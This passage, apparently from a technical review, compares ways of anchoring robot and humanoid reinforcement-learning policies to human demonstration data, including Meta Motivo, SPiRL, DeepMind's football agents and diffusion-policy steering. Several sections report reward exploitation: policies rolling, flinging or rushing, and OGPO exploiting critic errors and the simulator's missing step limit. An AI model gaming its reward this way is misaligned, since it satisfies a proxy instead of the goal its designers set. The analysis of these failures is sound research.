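The results on the arm-raising tasks are harder to explain by missing data. Standing with both hands at about head height is easy for a person, but Meta Motivo earned only 33% of TD3's return for it. Returns varied widely across the five trained models, with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 98. Some of the models must have found a reasonable solution, so the low average reflects unreliable training or a badly chosen code more than a limit from the human data.

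Increasing the model's size from 25 million to 288 million parameters also raised the average return from 152 to 180, or 72% of TD3's. This closed more than a quarter of the original gap with TD3 while the policy was still anchored to the same kind of data.

### The human evaluation

For each of the 45 rewards and 50 target poses, the researchers made one video of Meta Motivo and one of TD3. They trained three TD3 policies per task and used the one with the best score, which may have favoured the run that exploited the reward most. The raters did not know which method had produced each video, and the researchers randomised the videos' positions.

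The raters judged whether the humanoid in each of two videos had completed its task. The form showed the task as a target pose or described it in words, such as standing with the left hand at hip height and the right hand above the head. The raters then chose the more human-like video, or answered "both" or "neither".

| Tasks | Meta Motivo more human-like | TD3 more human-like | Both or neither |
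|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 50 target poses | 69% | 6% | 25% |

On the reward tasks, raters judged that Meta Motivo and TD3 succeeded about equally often, even though TD3 earned far more reward. This is possibly because the reward counts every step, while the raters judged only whether the humanoid did the task. A humanoid that starts walking two seconds late loses a fifth of the possible reward but still walks. The 39% gap in reward is therefore a poor measure of how often Meta Motivo failed.

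The results for target poses are less clear. By the automatic measure, TD3 reached the pose in at least 95% of trials and Meta Motivo in 48%. Success rates as judged by the raters were 11% lower for TD3 and 6% higher for Meta Motivo. The paper's appendix describes Meta Motivo as more successful than TD3 on these tasks, but changes of that size would still leave TD3 ahead.

Blind ratings are much stronger evidence of natural movement than the researchers' own impressions, and the separate question about success measures the true objective without relying on the proxy reward. The ratings support the suspicion that some of the extra reward from training from scratch comes from movements that nobody wants, as with the flinging swordfighter. They don't show how much of it does, because an unnatural movement can accompany a high reward without causing it. The two questions have to be read together,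 since the raters sometimes called Meta Motivo human-like on tasks they thought it had failed.

The human data's contribution was easier to see when the reward was vague. One running reward gave a point whenever the humanoid's horizontal speed exceeded about 1.4 metres per second, in any direction and with any gait. TD3 moved in a completely unnatural way under this reward. Meta Motivo ran forwards, probably because most running clips show people doing so. On nine tasks that combined walking with raised arms, Meta Motivo achieved 74% of TD3's return, but about 98% of the raters found its movement more natural.

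All of these ratings compare an anchored policy with an unanchored one. Tirinzoni and colleagues did not ask people to rate ASE or a TD3 policy with a style reward, so the study does not show whether a soft anchor during task training would have preserved more of the task reward at the same level of human-likeness.

### Removing or changing the anchor

Without the discriminator and the motion data, the same method almost completely failed. Its average return was 24, a tenth of TD3's, and it never reached a target pose or followed a clip. The humanoid learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. As with PULSE, human data made good behaviour easier to find, and this far outweighed any reward lost to the restriction.

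The choice of codes during pre-training had a similar effect. Normally, 60% of the codes came from clips, 20% from states the humanoid had reached and 20% from random points on a sphere. Using only codes from clips lowered task reward without improving imitation. Using only random codes made everything much worse.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also compared two ways of keeping the policy close to the motion data. They added actions from a trained FB-CPR policy to the data and replaced the discriminator with a term that rewarded the policy for choosing those actions. This did worse than the discriminator on both task reward and imitation, which fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that penalties on states can work where penalties on actions fail. In the same experiment, Tirinzoni and colleagues tried discriminator weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and the lowest worked best. Nobody rated the movement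 at different weights, so it is unknown how much human-likeness would be lost for each point of reward gained by lowering the weight.

### BFM-Zero on a real robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. Meta Motivo inspired the project, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*. BFM-Zero keeps the discriminator and adds a second critic for safety penalties, such as penalties for reaching a joint limit, slipping or touching one part of the body with another. It learned from 40 long recordings, and its training varied the robot's mass, ground friction and other conditions so that the policy would cope outside the simulator.

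In simulation, BFM-Zero's average return over 24 rewards was 222 out of a possible 500. This was about 26% below the 299 earned by an idealised version, which had full information about the robot's state and trained without the variations. BFM-Zero did about 2% worse than the idealised version at following clips and 11% worse at reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss on rewards partly to rewards that give few points for nearly correct behaviour, and suspect that the varied training data also made it harder to choose a good code. For a reward that required standing still, a few of the calculated codes performed very poorly.

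This 26% loss comes from preparing the policy for a real robot. It does not measure how much performance is lost by using the human data, because both versions used the same anchor. The comparison also included no equivalent of the TD3 policies or the human raters, so it cannot show whether Meta Motivo's trade-off between reward and human-likeness persists on real robots. The evidence from the robot is encouraging but mostly visual. The robot walked, sat, crouched and raised its arms in response to simple rewards. When people kicked it, pushed it or pulled it to the ground, it recovered in a way the researchers describe as natural.

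The human recordings also affected BFM-Zero through the sample states used to turn a reward into a code. States from the recordings gave better codes for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from BFM-Zero's own experience worked better for turning, crouching and moving with the body low, which the recordings covered less well.

Li and colleagues also searched for better codes when the calculated one failed. With 4 extra kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. A search in simulation, starting from the original code, found one that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds without changing the network. A similar search over sequences of codes cut the error in a leaping movement by about 29%. As with AnyBody, the choice of code explained some of the lost performance. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring codes is more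 likely than a single calculation to find one that exploits the reward.

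## SPiRL and humanoid football: a skill space combined with a KL penalty

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL (Skill-Prior RL), which combines a learned latent space of skills with a KL penalty. A high-level policy searches this space for reward, and a frozen decoder limits which movements it can make. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the codes that are common in the recorded data for the current state. PULSE, by contrast, does not penalise its high-level policy for moving away from the prior.

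### The SPiRL objective

In SPiRL, a skill is a sequence of H consecutive actions. Like PULSE, SPiRL has an encoder, a decoder and a state-dependent prior, but each code, a list of 10 numbers, represents a whole skill instead of a single action. If a robot's gripper is already on a kettle, the prior should favour lifting over sweeping. Training penalises the prior most for giving low probability to a skill that occurs in the data.

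For a new task, the high-level policy π picks a code z, and the robot carries out all H decoded actions before the policy picks again. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,z_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z_t\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where r̃ is the total reward over the H actions and p is the skill prior. This is the usual KL-penalised objective, applied to codes instead of raw actions. Each number in the code must also lie between −2 and 2, a hard limit much like the one in PLAS.

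SPiRL is a modification of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. Apart from a constant, that bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. SPiRL puts the learned prior in place of the uniform one, and the penalty then splits into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\log p(z\mid s)\big]$$

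The first part is the ordinary entropy bonus, which can stop a policy from collapsing onto a few codes but treats all codes alike. The second part rewards codes that are likely under the prior.

Training adjusts β to steer the average divergence towards a target, which Pertsch and colleagues set at 1 nat per skill for a maze and 5 nats for robot arms. With 5 nats, a policy can always choose from a set of codes that the prior would pick about once in 150 draws. Because the target applies to each skill, the total over 20 skills is 100 nats, five times the larger budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their teacher for a whole conversation. At these settings the penalty can guide a search, but it would do little to stop a policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward once it had found one.

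### Why the skill space needs a preference

Even a skill code of only ten numbers can be hard to search, because the numbers vary continuously and can encode as many skills as the decoder learns. A larger and more varied dataset adds skills, and most of them are useless in any given state. Suppose that one code in ten is useful at each decision and that a task needs six useful skills in a row. Choosing codes at random produces such a run once in a million attempts. Sampling them from a prior that puts half its probability on the useful codes produces one once in 64 attempts.

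In Pertsch and colleagues' maze, random codes often drove the agent into walls, while codes drawn from the prior took it through doorways and along corridors. SPiRL's decoder does not receive the state, so a code for moving right sends the agent right even into a wall. Giving the decoder the state did not help. Exploration without the prior remained poor, and learning with the prior sometimes got worse, perhaps because the same code then had different effects in different places.

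### Removing each anchor from SPiRL

The three test tasks used different kinds of data, and only one dataset came from people:

- In the maze, a planning program recorded 85,000 runs through small random layouts. The new task was to cross a maze four times larger, with a reward only near the goal.
- For block stacking, a noisy script recorded 37,000 sequences with five blocks. The new task had eleven blocks.
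- In a simulated kitchen, people remotely controlled a robot arm for 400 sequences, opening a microwave or moving a kettle, for instance. The new task was a sequence of four such jobs that the recordings did not contain.

Pertsch and colleagues then tested one variant with the skill space but no learned prior, and another with a learned prior over single raw actions but no skill space. The kitchen figures below describe example runs. The block figure for the raw-action prior is an upper limit of 1.5, the average number of blocks stacked by the best of all the alternatives.

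| Method | Reached the maze goal | Blocks stacked | Kitchen jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | Yes | 3.5 | 4 |
| Skill space, no prior | No | Rarely any | 1 |
| Prior over raw actions, no skill space | No | At most 1.5 | 2 |

The skill space without the prior did no better than SAC trained from scratch, and sometimes did worse. ASE and PULSE had much more success with a latent space alone. Part of the difference may be that their decoders receive the body's state at every step and help keep a humanoid balanced whichever code the policy picks.

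The raw-action variant is harder to interpret because it removes both the restriction to recorded skills and the grouping of actions into sequences. Pertsch and colleagues attribute its failure to the missing sequences. If they are right, the table shows that planning in longer steps helps, but it provides little evidence on whether forbidding unrecorded movements helps.

The SPiRL experiments don't test resistance to reward exploitation. The policies were rewarded mostly for results, such as one block on top of another, so they had few ways to earn reward without doing the task. Pertsch and colleagues measured how fast the policies learned and how often they succeeded, but did not separately assess how the robot behaved.

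They tested whether the penalty is needed throughout training. When they started the high-level policy as a copy of the prior but trained it with SAC's entropy bonus instead of the penalty, it soon drifted away from the prior and learned much more slowly. The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards uniform randomness, so this test does not show what would happen with neither the bonus nor the penalty. The bonus may have caused some of the damage, since PULSE's policies did well after merely starting near the prior. In the opposite test, policies that started from random weights could still learn with the penalty, though more slowly and only after drawing their early skills directly from the prior.

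Poor data made the skill prior less useful. When random actions made up half of the block-stacking data, SPiRL stacked 2.0 blocks instead of 3.5, and when they made up three quarters, it stacked 1.0. In the maze, Pertsch and colleagues replaced the planner's data with runs from an imitation policy that hit walls 2.5 times per run. SPiRL still learned to reach a distant goal every time within a million steps, while the version without the prior had not reached it after three million.

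### ASPiRe and badly matched priors

A prior can also be a bad guide because it mixes good recordings of different tasks. Xu, Veloso and Song (2022), in *ASPiRe*, argue that SPiRL's single prior learns an average of everything in its dataset. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a bell-shaped prior is centred on the obstacle. (Pertsch and colleagues had tried priors with several peaks and found them no better on their own tasks.)

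ASPiRe trains a separate prior for each kind of behaviour, such as navigating a maze, avoiding an obstacle or pushing a box. The data came from planners, hand-written rules and previously trained policies, and the researchers had to label it by task. The high-level policy then pays

$$\beta\sum_i w_i(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z\mid s)\,\|\,p_i(z\mid s)\big)$$

where the weights w_i add up to one and depend on the state. Another network learns to set them so that the combined prior favours skills with a high value according to the critic.

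The distribution with the lowest penalty is a weighted geometric mean of the priors, so a skill is likely only if it has a reasonable probability under every prior that carries much weight. This is useful when a robot has to push a box and avoid an obstacle at the same time, but it also lets an irrelevant prior suppress a useful skill. For example, if a useful skill has a probability of 0.1 under the navigation prior and 0.00001 under an irrelevant pushing prior, the geometric mean with equal weights is 0.001 before rescaling, a hundred times lower than under the navigation prior alone.

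Xu and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze while avoiding an obstacle, with no box to push. ASPiRe learned to give the pushing prior little weight and clearly outperformed a version that weighted the priors equally. When the task also included pushing, equal weights worked nearly as well. On the pushing task, they also tried one prior at a time. The ant failed to learn with only the navigation prior or only the avoidance prior. With only the pushing prior, it did fairly well, but not in layouts where it had to travel through the maze. ASPiRe succeeded with the same decoder as these single-prior policies, so the skills were available and the choice of reference caused the failures.

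The same paper directly compares confining a policy to its priors with penalising it for leaving them. In the confined versions, the policy could only adjust how it mixed the priors, and it drew its skills straight from the mixture. Xu and colleagues tried this with an earlier method called MCP and with ASPiRe's own combined prior. Both did much worse than ASPiRe in the two maze environments. The researchers suggest that the priors favour sensible skills but are too random to solve a task by themselves, so the policy still has to settle on the few skills that work. This is good evidence in favour of the penalty for task success. The experiment did not look at reward exploitation, where the penalised policy's extra freedom might have been a disadvantage.

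Loosening the penalty did not steadily improve performance either. In a maze with a simple moving point, target divergences of 12 and 18 worked equally well. A target of 6 kept the policy too close to the priors to solve the task reliably, and a target of 32 gave it so little guidance that it learned inefficiently. The ant maze showed the same pattern, with a target of 10 too tight and one of 50 too loose.

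### Motor primitives for humanoid football

DeepMind combined a skill space with a KL penalty on a much larger scale to train simulated humanoids to play football. The decoder follows the design in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control* (Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2018), which resembles PULSE but is several years older. Merel and colleagues trained 2,707 policies to imitate one short motion-capture clip each, then compressed them all into a single decoder that takes codes of 60 numbers. During compression, a penalty kept the codes close to a simple, slowly changing random process. A new high-level policy learned to chase moving targets faster, and performed better at the end of training, with decoders trained under a stronger penalty than with one trained under a very weak penalty. The researchers thought the movement looked fairly human, but they did not measure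 this. As with ASE, even random codes produce coherent movement, according to DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence*.

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained the decoder on an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from staged football scenes and then froze it. The decoder takes a code of 60 numbers, which is larger than a raw action of 56 joint controls. The code in ASE is also larger than a raw action.

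The decoder encodes nothing about the ball because the recordings did not track it. Liu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train separate policies, each acting through the decoder, on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. They then distilled these policies into drill priors that do not receive the drill's target, so the dribbling prior dribbles in no particular direction. The human data shapes the players' movements, but the reference for the KL penalty comes from policies trained on hand-written drill rewards.

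In two-against-two matches, each player maximises its reward minus

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\mu_i\Big)\right]$$

where μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill priors. ASPiRe's penalty favours skills that all the weighted priors make likely, but here one drill is enough. With equal weights, a player that copies one drill exactly has a divergence of at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, however little it resembles the other three. Players could therefore switch drills cheaply, and they did. Their choices were usually closest to the following drill, but moved away from it and towards the kicking drills as they prepared to kick.

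Population-based training tuned β and the drill weights by repeatedly replacing weak players with copies of others and varying their settings. Match results therefore determined how strongly the penalty held the players to the drills.

### What happened without the drill penalty

Liu and colleagues trained three populations of 16 players with the full method and three without the drill penalty. Both versions had the same decoder and the same extra rewards for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the goal. Without the penalty, all three populations learned degenerate movement. In two of them, the players crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, the players learned to run but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the simulation's rules allowed.

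A decoder trained on human footballers had allowed all of this. About 8% of its training clips showed goalkeepers diving, slide tackles or players getting up, which Liu and colleagues included so that the humanoids could recover from falls. The same clips probably made rolling easier too, since it is difficult to keep other floor movements out of a latent space that has to include getting up.

The rolling players look like the flinging swordfighter, but the swordfighter gained reward from its strange movements. The best players trained without drill priors had poor match ratings, and they moved more slowly and sent the ball towards the goal more slowly than those trained with the priors. This was mostly a failure of search rather than proxy exploitation, because rolling is easier to learn than running and training then got stuck on it. With the penalty, all three populations reached similarly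 high ratings. Like the SPiRL results, these ratings measure success at the task, so they are little help in predicting how the players would respond to a reward that was high for bad football.

The drill penalty was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues kept it but rewarded only goals scored and conceded, players learned to score but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. No variant removed the decoder, so the study shows that restricting players to the decoder's skills was not enough without the penalty, but it does not show whether the penalty would have worked without the decoder.

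A later project on real robots suggests that a decoder is not always necessary. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes training 51-centimetre humanoids to play one against one, with no motion capture of people and no latent space. The policy controlled the joints directly, while training pulled it towards two skills learned beforehand, scoring and getting up. Without those skills, the robot either rolled on the ground or stood upright and never learned to score. But this robot has only 20 joints, and its reward included terms for staying upright and limiting the strain on its knees, so it is only loosely comparable to Liu and colleagues' humanoids.

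Haarnoja and colleagues also switched the penalty off once the policy's performance passed a set threshold, which let the policy improve on its starting skills. On the real robot, it walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the manufacturer's scripted gait, and it learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of a foot. It got up in much the same way after each fall, but its walking varied widely. The researchers think the consistency in getting up may be a lasting effect of the penalty for diverging from the original get-up skill, which they had built from hand-designed poses.

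## Online fine-tuning of robot policies: steering a frozen model or updating its weights

A robot arm trained on human demonstrations is often unreliable at its task. Engineers can improve it with reinforcement learning, either by freezing the network and learning to steer it or by updating all of its weights. The reward in these experiments is mostly task success, such as a cube landing in a bowl, so the policy has little room to exploit a proxy. Comparing the two methods therefore shows more directly than the animation studies how much real task performance a hard restriction gives up.

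### Noise as a latent action space

Many of these robots run on a diffusion policy, which learns to remove random noise from demonstrated actions. To act, the policy starts from noise, a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and refines it in several steps into an action. Different starting noise leads to different actions, so the policy may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. Flow-matching policies work in much the same way, and the results below cover both.

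If the denoising steps add no randomness, the action depends only on the state and the starting noise. The network then has the same form as the decoder in ASE or PULSE, with the noise as the code. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called DSRL, which freezes the network and trains a small second policy to choose the starting noise instead of drawing it at random. Training needs only the frozen network's outputs, so steering a large model took a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, whereas updating all the model's weights would take about 70 GB.

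The frozen network learned from Gaussian noise, so its output is unreliable for noise that a Gaussian would rarely produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore keep each number in the noise within a fixed range, usually ±1.5 in their simulated tasks. About 87% of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian fall inside that range.

DSRL also uses the fact that many noise lists lead to nearly the same action. It trains one critic to estimate the future reward of actions and a second to estimate the future reward of noise. The second critic learns by running random noise through the frozen network and copying the first critic's estimate for the resulting action, so it can estimate the value of noise that the robot has never tried. On Square, a simulated insertion task, this approach halved the number of samples needed.

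### Results of steering

The table shows how often real robots succeeded before and after steering. π0 is a general-purpose robot policy that follows language commands and has 3.3 billion parameters.

| Task | Frozen policy | Before | After | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | Diffusion policy, 10 demonstrations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | π0 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
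| Put a spoon on a plate | π0 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The spoon result could easily be chance, but the other two gains are too large to be chance. On the cube task, Wagenmaker and colleagues also tried RLPD, which trains a new policy from the same demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. It failed all 10 trials, even when a person corrected it during training. The hard restriction made the task learnable within 40 episodes, much as PULSE's latent space made climbing stairs easier to learn.

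In simulation, steering raised π0's success at putting cream cheese in a tray from about 20% to about 100% within roughly 10,000 steps. π0 produces 50 actions at a time, each with 32 numbers, so its noise has 1,600 numbers. The steering policy chose only 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 actions.

Two other methods that leave π0's weights unchanged barely improved it. One adds a learned correction to each action. The other, V-GPS, is a form of best-of-n that samples several actions and selects among them using a learned value estimate. Part of the gap between V-GPS and steering may come from best-of-n's cap on the density ratio, which does not apply to a steering policy. But the two methods also learn their value estimates differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the cap.

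### Updating every weight

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) compared steering with OGPO, a method that updates the whole policy. OGPO trains critics on all of the robot's past attempts. For a state from those attempts, the current policy generates 32 possible actions, which takes computation but no robot time. OGPO then adjusts every denoising step to make actions with above-average critic scores more likely and the others less likely. Each update can move the policy only slightly away from a running average of its recent weights, but that average moves with the policy. Only its starting point ties basic OGPO to the demonstrations.

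All methods started from the same demonstration-trained policies, which succeeded at most about half the time, and none could use the demonstrations again. Patil and colleagues also strengthened DSRL with two additions that they gave OGPO. Their version generates several choices of latent noise and keeps the one with the highest critic score (best-of-n), and an imitation loss pulls it towards choices that led to success. DSRL therefore did not lose to OGPO for lack of these additions. In OGPO's ablation, best-of-n added little to performance and imitating successes added much more.

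The paper plots success on each task as curves and summarises which methods learned reliably on each type of task:

| Type of task | OGPO | DSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of mixed quality | Reliable | Reliable |
| Partial demonstrations | Reliable | Reliable |
| Long tasks | Reliable | Only with settings tuned for each task |
| Dexterous hand | Reliable | Only with settings tuned for each task |
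| High precision | Reliable | Not even with tuning |

A method can learn reliably without reaching high success. On simulated kitchen tasks, where the starting policy was poor, steering ended with a lower level of success than OGPO. OGPO was not the best method on every task, however. It was weaker on the dexterous hand, where a method that adds small learned corrections to the policy's actions did well.

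Patil and colleagues give two reasons why steering stalls. It can select only among actions that the frozen policy already produces, so it does badly if good actions are missing. It also leaves the later denoising steps unchanged, which they argue hurts tasks that need high precision. To test whether small corrections would help, they combined steering with a learned correction to the final action. On Square, the combination did better than either method alone but worse than OGPO. On ToolHang, where the robot has to insert a part and hang a tool on it, training was unstable.

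Some of the failures probably came from unstable training rather than from the restriction. DSRL's performance sometimes collapsed despite heavy tuning. Patil and colleagues suspect this was partly because they used flow-matching policies, but that is doubtful, since Wagenmaker and colleagues successfully steered π0, which is also a flow-matching policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues also reached near-perfect success on Square, so steering a frozen policy can work for at least one precise insertion task.

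Freezing the weights explains less of DSRL's sample efficiency than early comparisons suggested. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that DSRL, which steers a frozen model, needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than rival methods, including DPPO, which updates a diffusion policy's weights. But DSRL also reuses old attempts, while DPPO learns only from its latest ones. OGPO updates the weights and reuses old attempts, and its strengthened version needed about a tenth as many samples as DPPO on two tasks. However, OGPO's results all come from simulation, and generating so many actions per update takes a lot of computation for a model as large as π0.

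### Exploiting the critic

A reward for success is hard to exploit, but a policy can exploit errors in the critic that estimates it. Patil and colleagues found that basic OGPO did this. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was complete, so faster success earned more. On the long, precise tasks, successful runs quickly became shorter while the success rate fluctuated or stopped rising. The policy had learned to rush, sometimes with actions that did not account for the robot's joint limits.

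The problem was worse when the critics worked from camera images. On Square, the policy failed to improve with image-based critics, but it improved when the critics received the exact positions of the objects, even if the policy itself saw only images. The imitation loss on the robot's own successes helped. So did changing an action's probability only when all the critics agreed on whether the action was better or worse than average, which made training from images stable.

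Patil and colleagues argue that such targeted fixes work better than penalising the policy's distance from the original. Their main comparison does not test this, because none of the rival methods in it penalises KL divergence from the original policy.

In another of their experiments, PushT, a simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block into place, and the simulator sets no limit on how far the pusher can move in one step. The free policy, OGPO, learned to make larger moves than the demonstrators and finished sooner, with full success, while the steered policy, DSRL, stayed close to the demonstrated movements. OGPO's solution is better if the only objective is to place the block, but it exploits the simulator if the movements also have to suit a real robot. Adding a penalty for large moves brought OGPO back towards the demonstrations, but someone had to know that the penalty was needed.

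### Limiting how far the noise can move

In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) loosened DSRL's noise limit to 100 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The noise became increasingly extreme and performance fell. This shows the risk of removing the limit, but it is not evidence against DSRL as published, which allows only ±1.5 on this task. PULSE carries the same risk because its corrections are unbounded.

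Their method, LP-DS, still draws random noise ε but adds a learned shift Δ to it:

$$w=\varepsilon+\Delta(s,\varepsilon),\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta(s,\varepsilon)\|^2\le\delta$$

Training raises a penalty on the shift when the average squared shift exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise. For small shifts, the KL divergence from the original noise is about half the average squared shift. The usual setting of δ = 0.35 therefore allows about 0.18 nats per decision, far less than the 5 nats per skill that SPiRL allowed for its robot arms. Like SPiRL, LP-DS puts a soft limit on the codes of a frozen decoder, and it also keeps a fixed bound on the noise.

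With both limits in place, LP-DS matched or beat DSRL and three other methods on most of ten simulated tasks. On Walker2D, a walking task, it scored about 5,000, and the next best method scored about 4,000. It also did well on the dexterous hand, where DSRL had performed poorly in the *OGPO* comparison. Better control of the noise can evidently recover some of the performance that seems lost when the weights are frozen.

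In an ablation on a pen-turning task, removing the penalty on the shift lowered success and made the actions less varied. Removing only the fixed bound did little harm, but removing both gave the worst results. On Walker2D, adding the learned shift to the finished action instead of to the noise gave a much lower return. The frozen network still turns shifted noise into a coordinated movement, but a correction added to its output may disrupt that coordination.

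Simsir and Oguz also tested how much variety a policy's behaviour keeps under steering. They trained a policy to travel to any of four equally good goals, froze it and then steered it. It still reached all four goals with δ = 0.01 and several with δ = 0.05, but settled on one with δ = 0.1. DSRL settled on one goal immediately.

A limit as tight as δ = 0.1, or about 0.05 nats per step by the approximation above, allows this because it applies to the average over steps. In a run of 20 steps, the policy can therefore diverge from the original by about 1 nat at the moment it chooses a direction. If the original policy picks each goal equally often, that is enough to reach the same goal in about nine runs out of ten.

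Freezing a policy's weights does not by itself keep its actions varied. On the pen task, both steering methods reduced the variety of the robot's actions, though LP-DS reduced it less. DPPO, which updates the weights, kept variety close to that of the original policy. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues likewise found that OGPO kept actions varied wherever the differences between them did not affect success.

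With a steering policy trained in simulation, LP-DS raised a real Franka arm's success from 18 to 33 out of 40 trials at moving a cube, and from 11 to 17 out of 20 at hanging up a mug. Simsir and Oguz compared LP-DS only with the frozen policy, so the trials do not show whether LP-DS, with its tighter limit, would outperform DSRL on a real robot.

### One fixed noise vector

The smallest change to a frozen policy is to give it the same noise at every step. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested this on 51 tasks in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*. In the simplest version, they draw a set of random noise vectors, run the policy for a few episodes with each, and keep the vector with the highest average reward, which they call a golden ticket. The method trains no network, and the chosen noise does not depend on what the robot sees.

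A golden ticket beat ordinary random noise on 46 of the 51 tasks, in episodes that the search had not used. In simulation, success at moving a can rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. The same approach worked on a real arm:

| Task | Random noise | Golden ticket | Test episodes | Search episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 | 150 |
| Assembling a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 | 61 |
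| Picking up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 | 50 |
| Pushing a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 | 50 |

This is best-of-n applied to whole policies instead of single outputs. The block search tried six vectors, so no vector became more than six times as likely as in a random draw. With so few candidates, large gains are possible only if good vectors are common, which depends on the task. On the simulated can task, 2.5% of 200 vectors beat random noise, but on one π0 task more than half did.

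On three π0 tasks, random search needed about as many samples as DSRL. DSRL improved π0 on these tasks only when it chose 32 noise values and repeated them, not when it had to choose all 1,600. Patil, Biza and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned DSRL may do better, since it can adapt the noise to the situation.

The block search also found a vector that succeeded in only 2 of 50 episodes, although the same policy with random noise succeeded 80% of the time. A network trained on people doing the task properly could therefore easily be steered into failing, and a steering policy with a flawed reward could choose that behaviour every time. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that freezing a policy offers little protection from a bad reward, although none of them used a bad reward in training.

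### When the demonstrations set the ceiling

Steering can only produce actions that the frozen network can produce, so the demonstrations limit what steering can achieve. But as with AnyBody, a low success rate does not show that a policy has reached that limit. Steering raised the cube policy from two successes in ten trials to nine without changing its weights, so the frozen network already had the skill.

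Steering can also work when the demonstrations are poor. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained separate policies for the can task on data from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. The policies differed greatly before steering, but all reached similar success rates afterwards. The one trained on inexperienced operators' data took longer to learn and was slightly slower at the task. The network can also produce behaviour that people never showed it. When Patil, Biza and colleagues ran a policy in an obstacle course with 300 fixed noise vectors, a few of the vectors produced a route that no demonstration had taken.

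The limit matters most when the demonstrations are so narrow that almost any noise gives the same action, leaving the steering policy almost nothing to choose from. It also matters when the best solution lies outside the demonstrated range, as with the larger moves OGPO used in PushT. It is less clear whether the limit matters for tasks that need high precision. ToolHang is the best candidate, because DSRL failed there even with tuning while OGPO learned the task, but unstable training could also explain DSRL's failure.

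Wagenmaker and colleagues know of no way to predict how much steering can improve a given policy. A search for golden tickets gives a quick first estimate, but a failed search doesn't rule out improvement. For example, the search found no single vector that beat random noise on Square, an insertion task that DSRL nearly solved by choosing different noise in different states.

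## Offline robot learning: four kinds of anchor against a learned critic

When a robot can act during training and its critic overestimates an action, the robot takes that action and earns less than predicted, and the next update lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction because the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and takes no action of its own until training is over. This suits tasks where trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

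As with OGPO, the policy here can mainly exploit the critic. The proxy reward is therefore the critic's estimate, and the true objective is the reward or success the policy achieves once researchers run it. In most of the simulated tests, the recordings came from scripts or trained policies instead of people, but the anchors work the same way.

### Why a critic overrates unfamiliar actions

For a recorded action a in state s, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

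$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the recordings, but a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. If the recordings contain nothing like a′ in that state, no data constrains the estimate Q(s′, a′), which may be far too high or too low. The policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose ones whose estimates are too high. The error also spreads back to the estimates for earlier actions that are in the recordings. The discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, shrinks the error at each step, but with γ = 0.99 an overestimate of 10 still adds about 3.7 to the estimate for an action 100 steps earlier.

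Zhou and colleagues tested offline learning on a real robot that had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth, guided by touch. The data came from about 7,000 steps of an earlier training run and five episodes by an expert policy. Plain imitation failed because most of the data was poor, and TD3, the algorithm behind Meta Motivo's unanchored rivals, did even worse. PLAS, the team's latent-space method, performed about as well as the expert.

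### PLAS and the case against divergence penalties

Zhou and colleagues saw two practical weaknesses in penalising a policy for diverging from the data. The penalty competes with the critic's estimate during training, and even BEAR, which sets a maximum divergence, almost never stayed within it. Divergence also depends on how often each action appears in the data. Suppose that 10% of the recordings come from an expert and the rest from a mediocre policy. A policy that always acts like the expert then has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, per decision, although all its actions are in the data. A policy that acts in a latent space can choose the expert's actions every time without a penalty.

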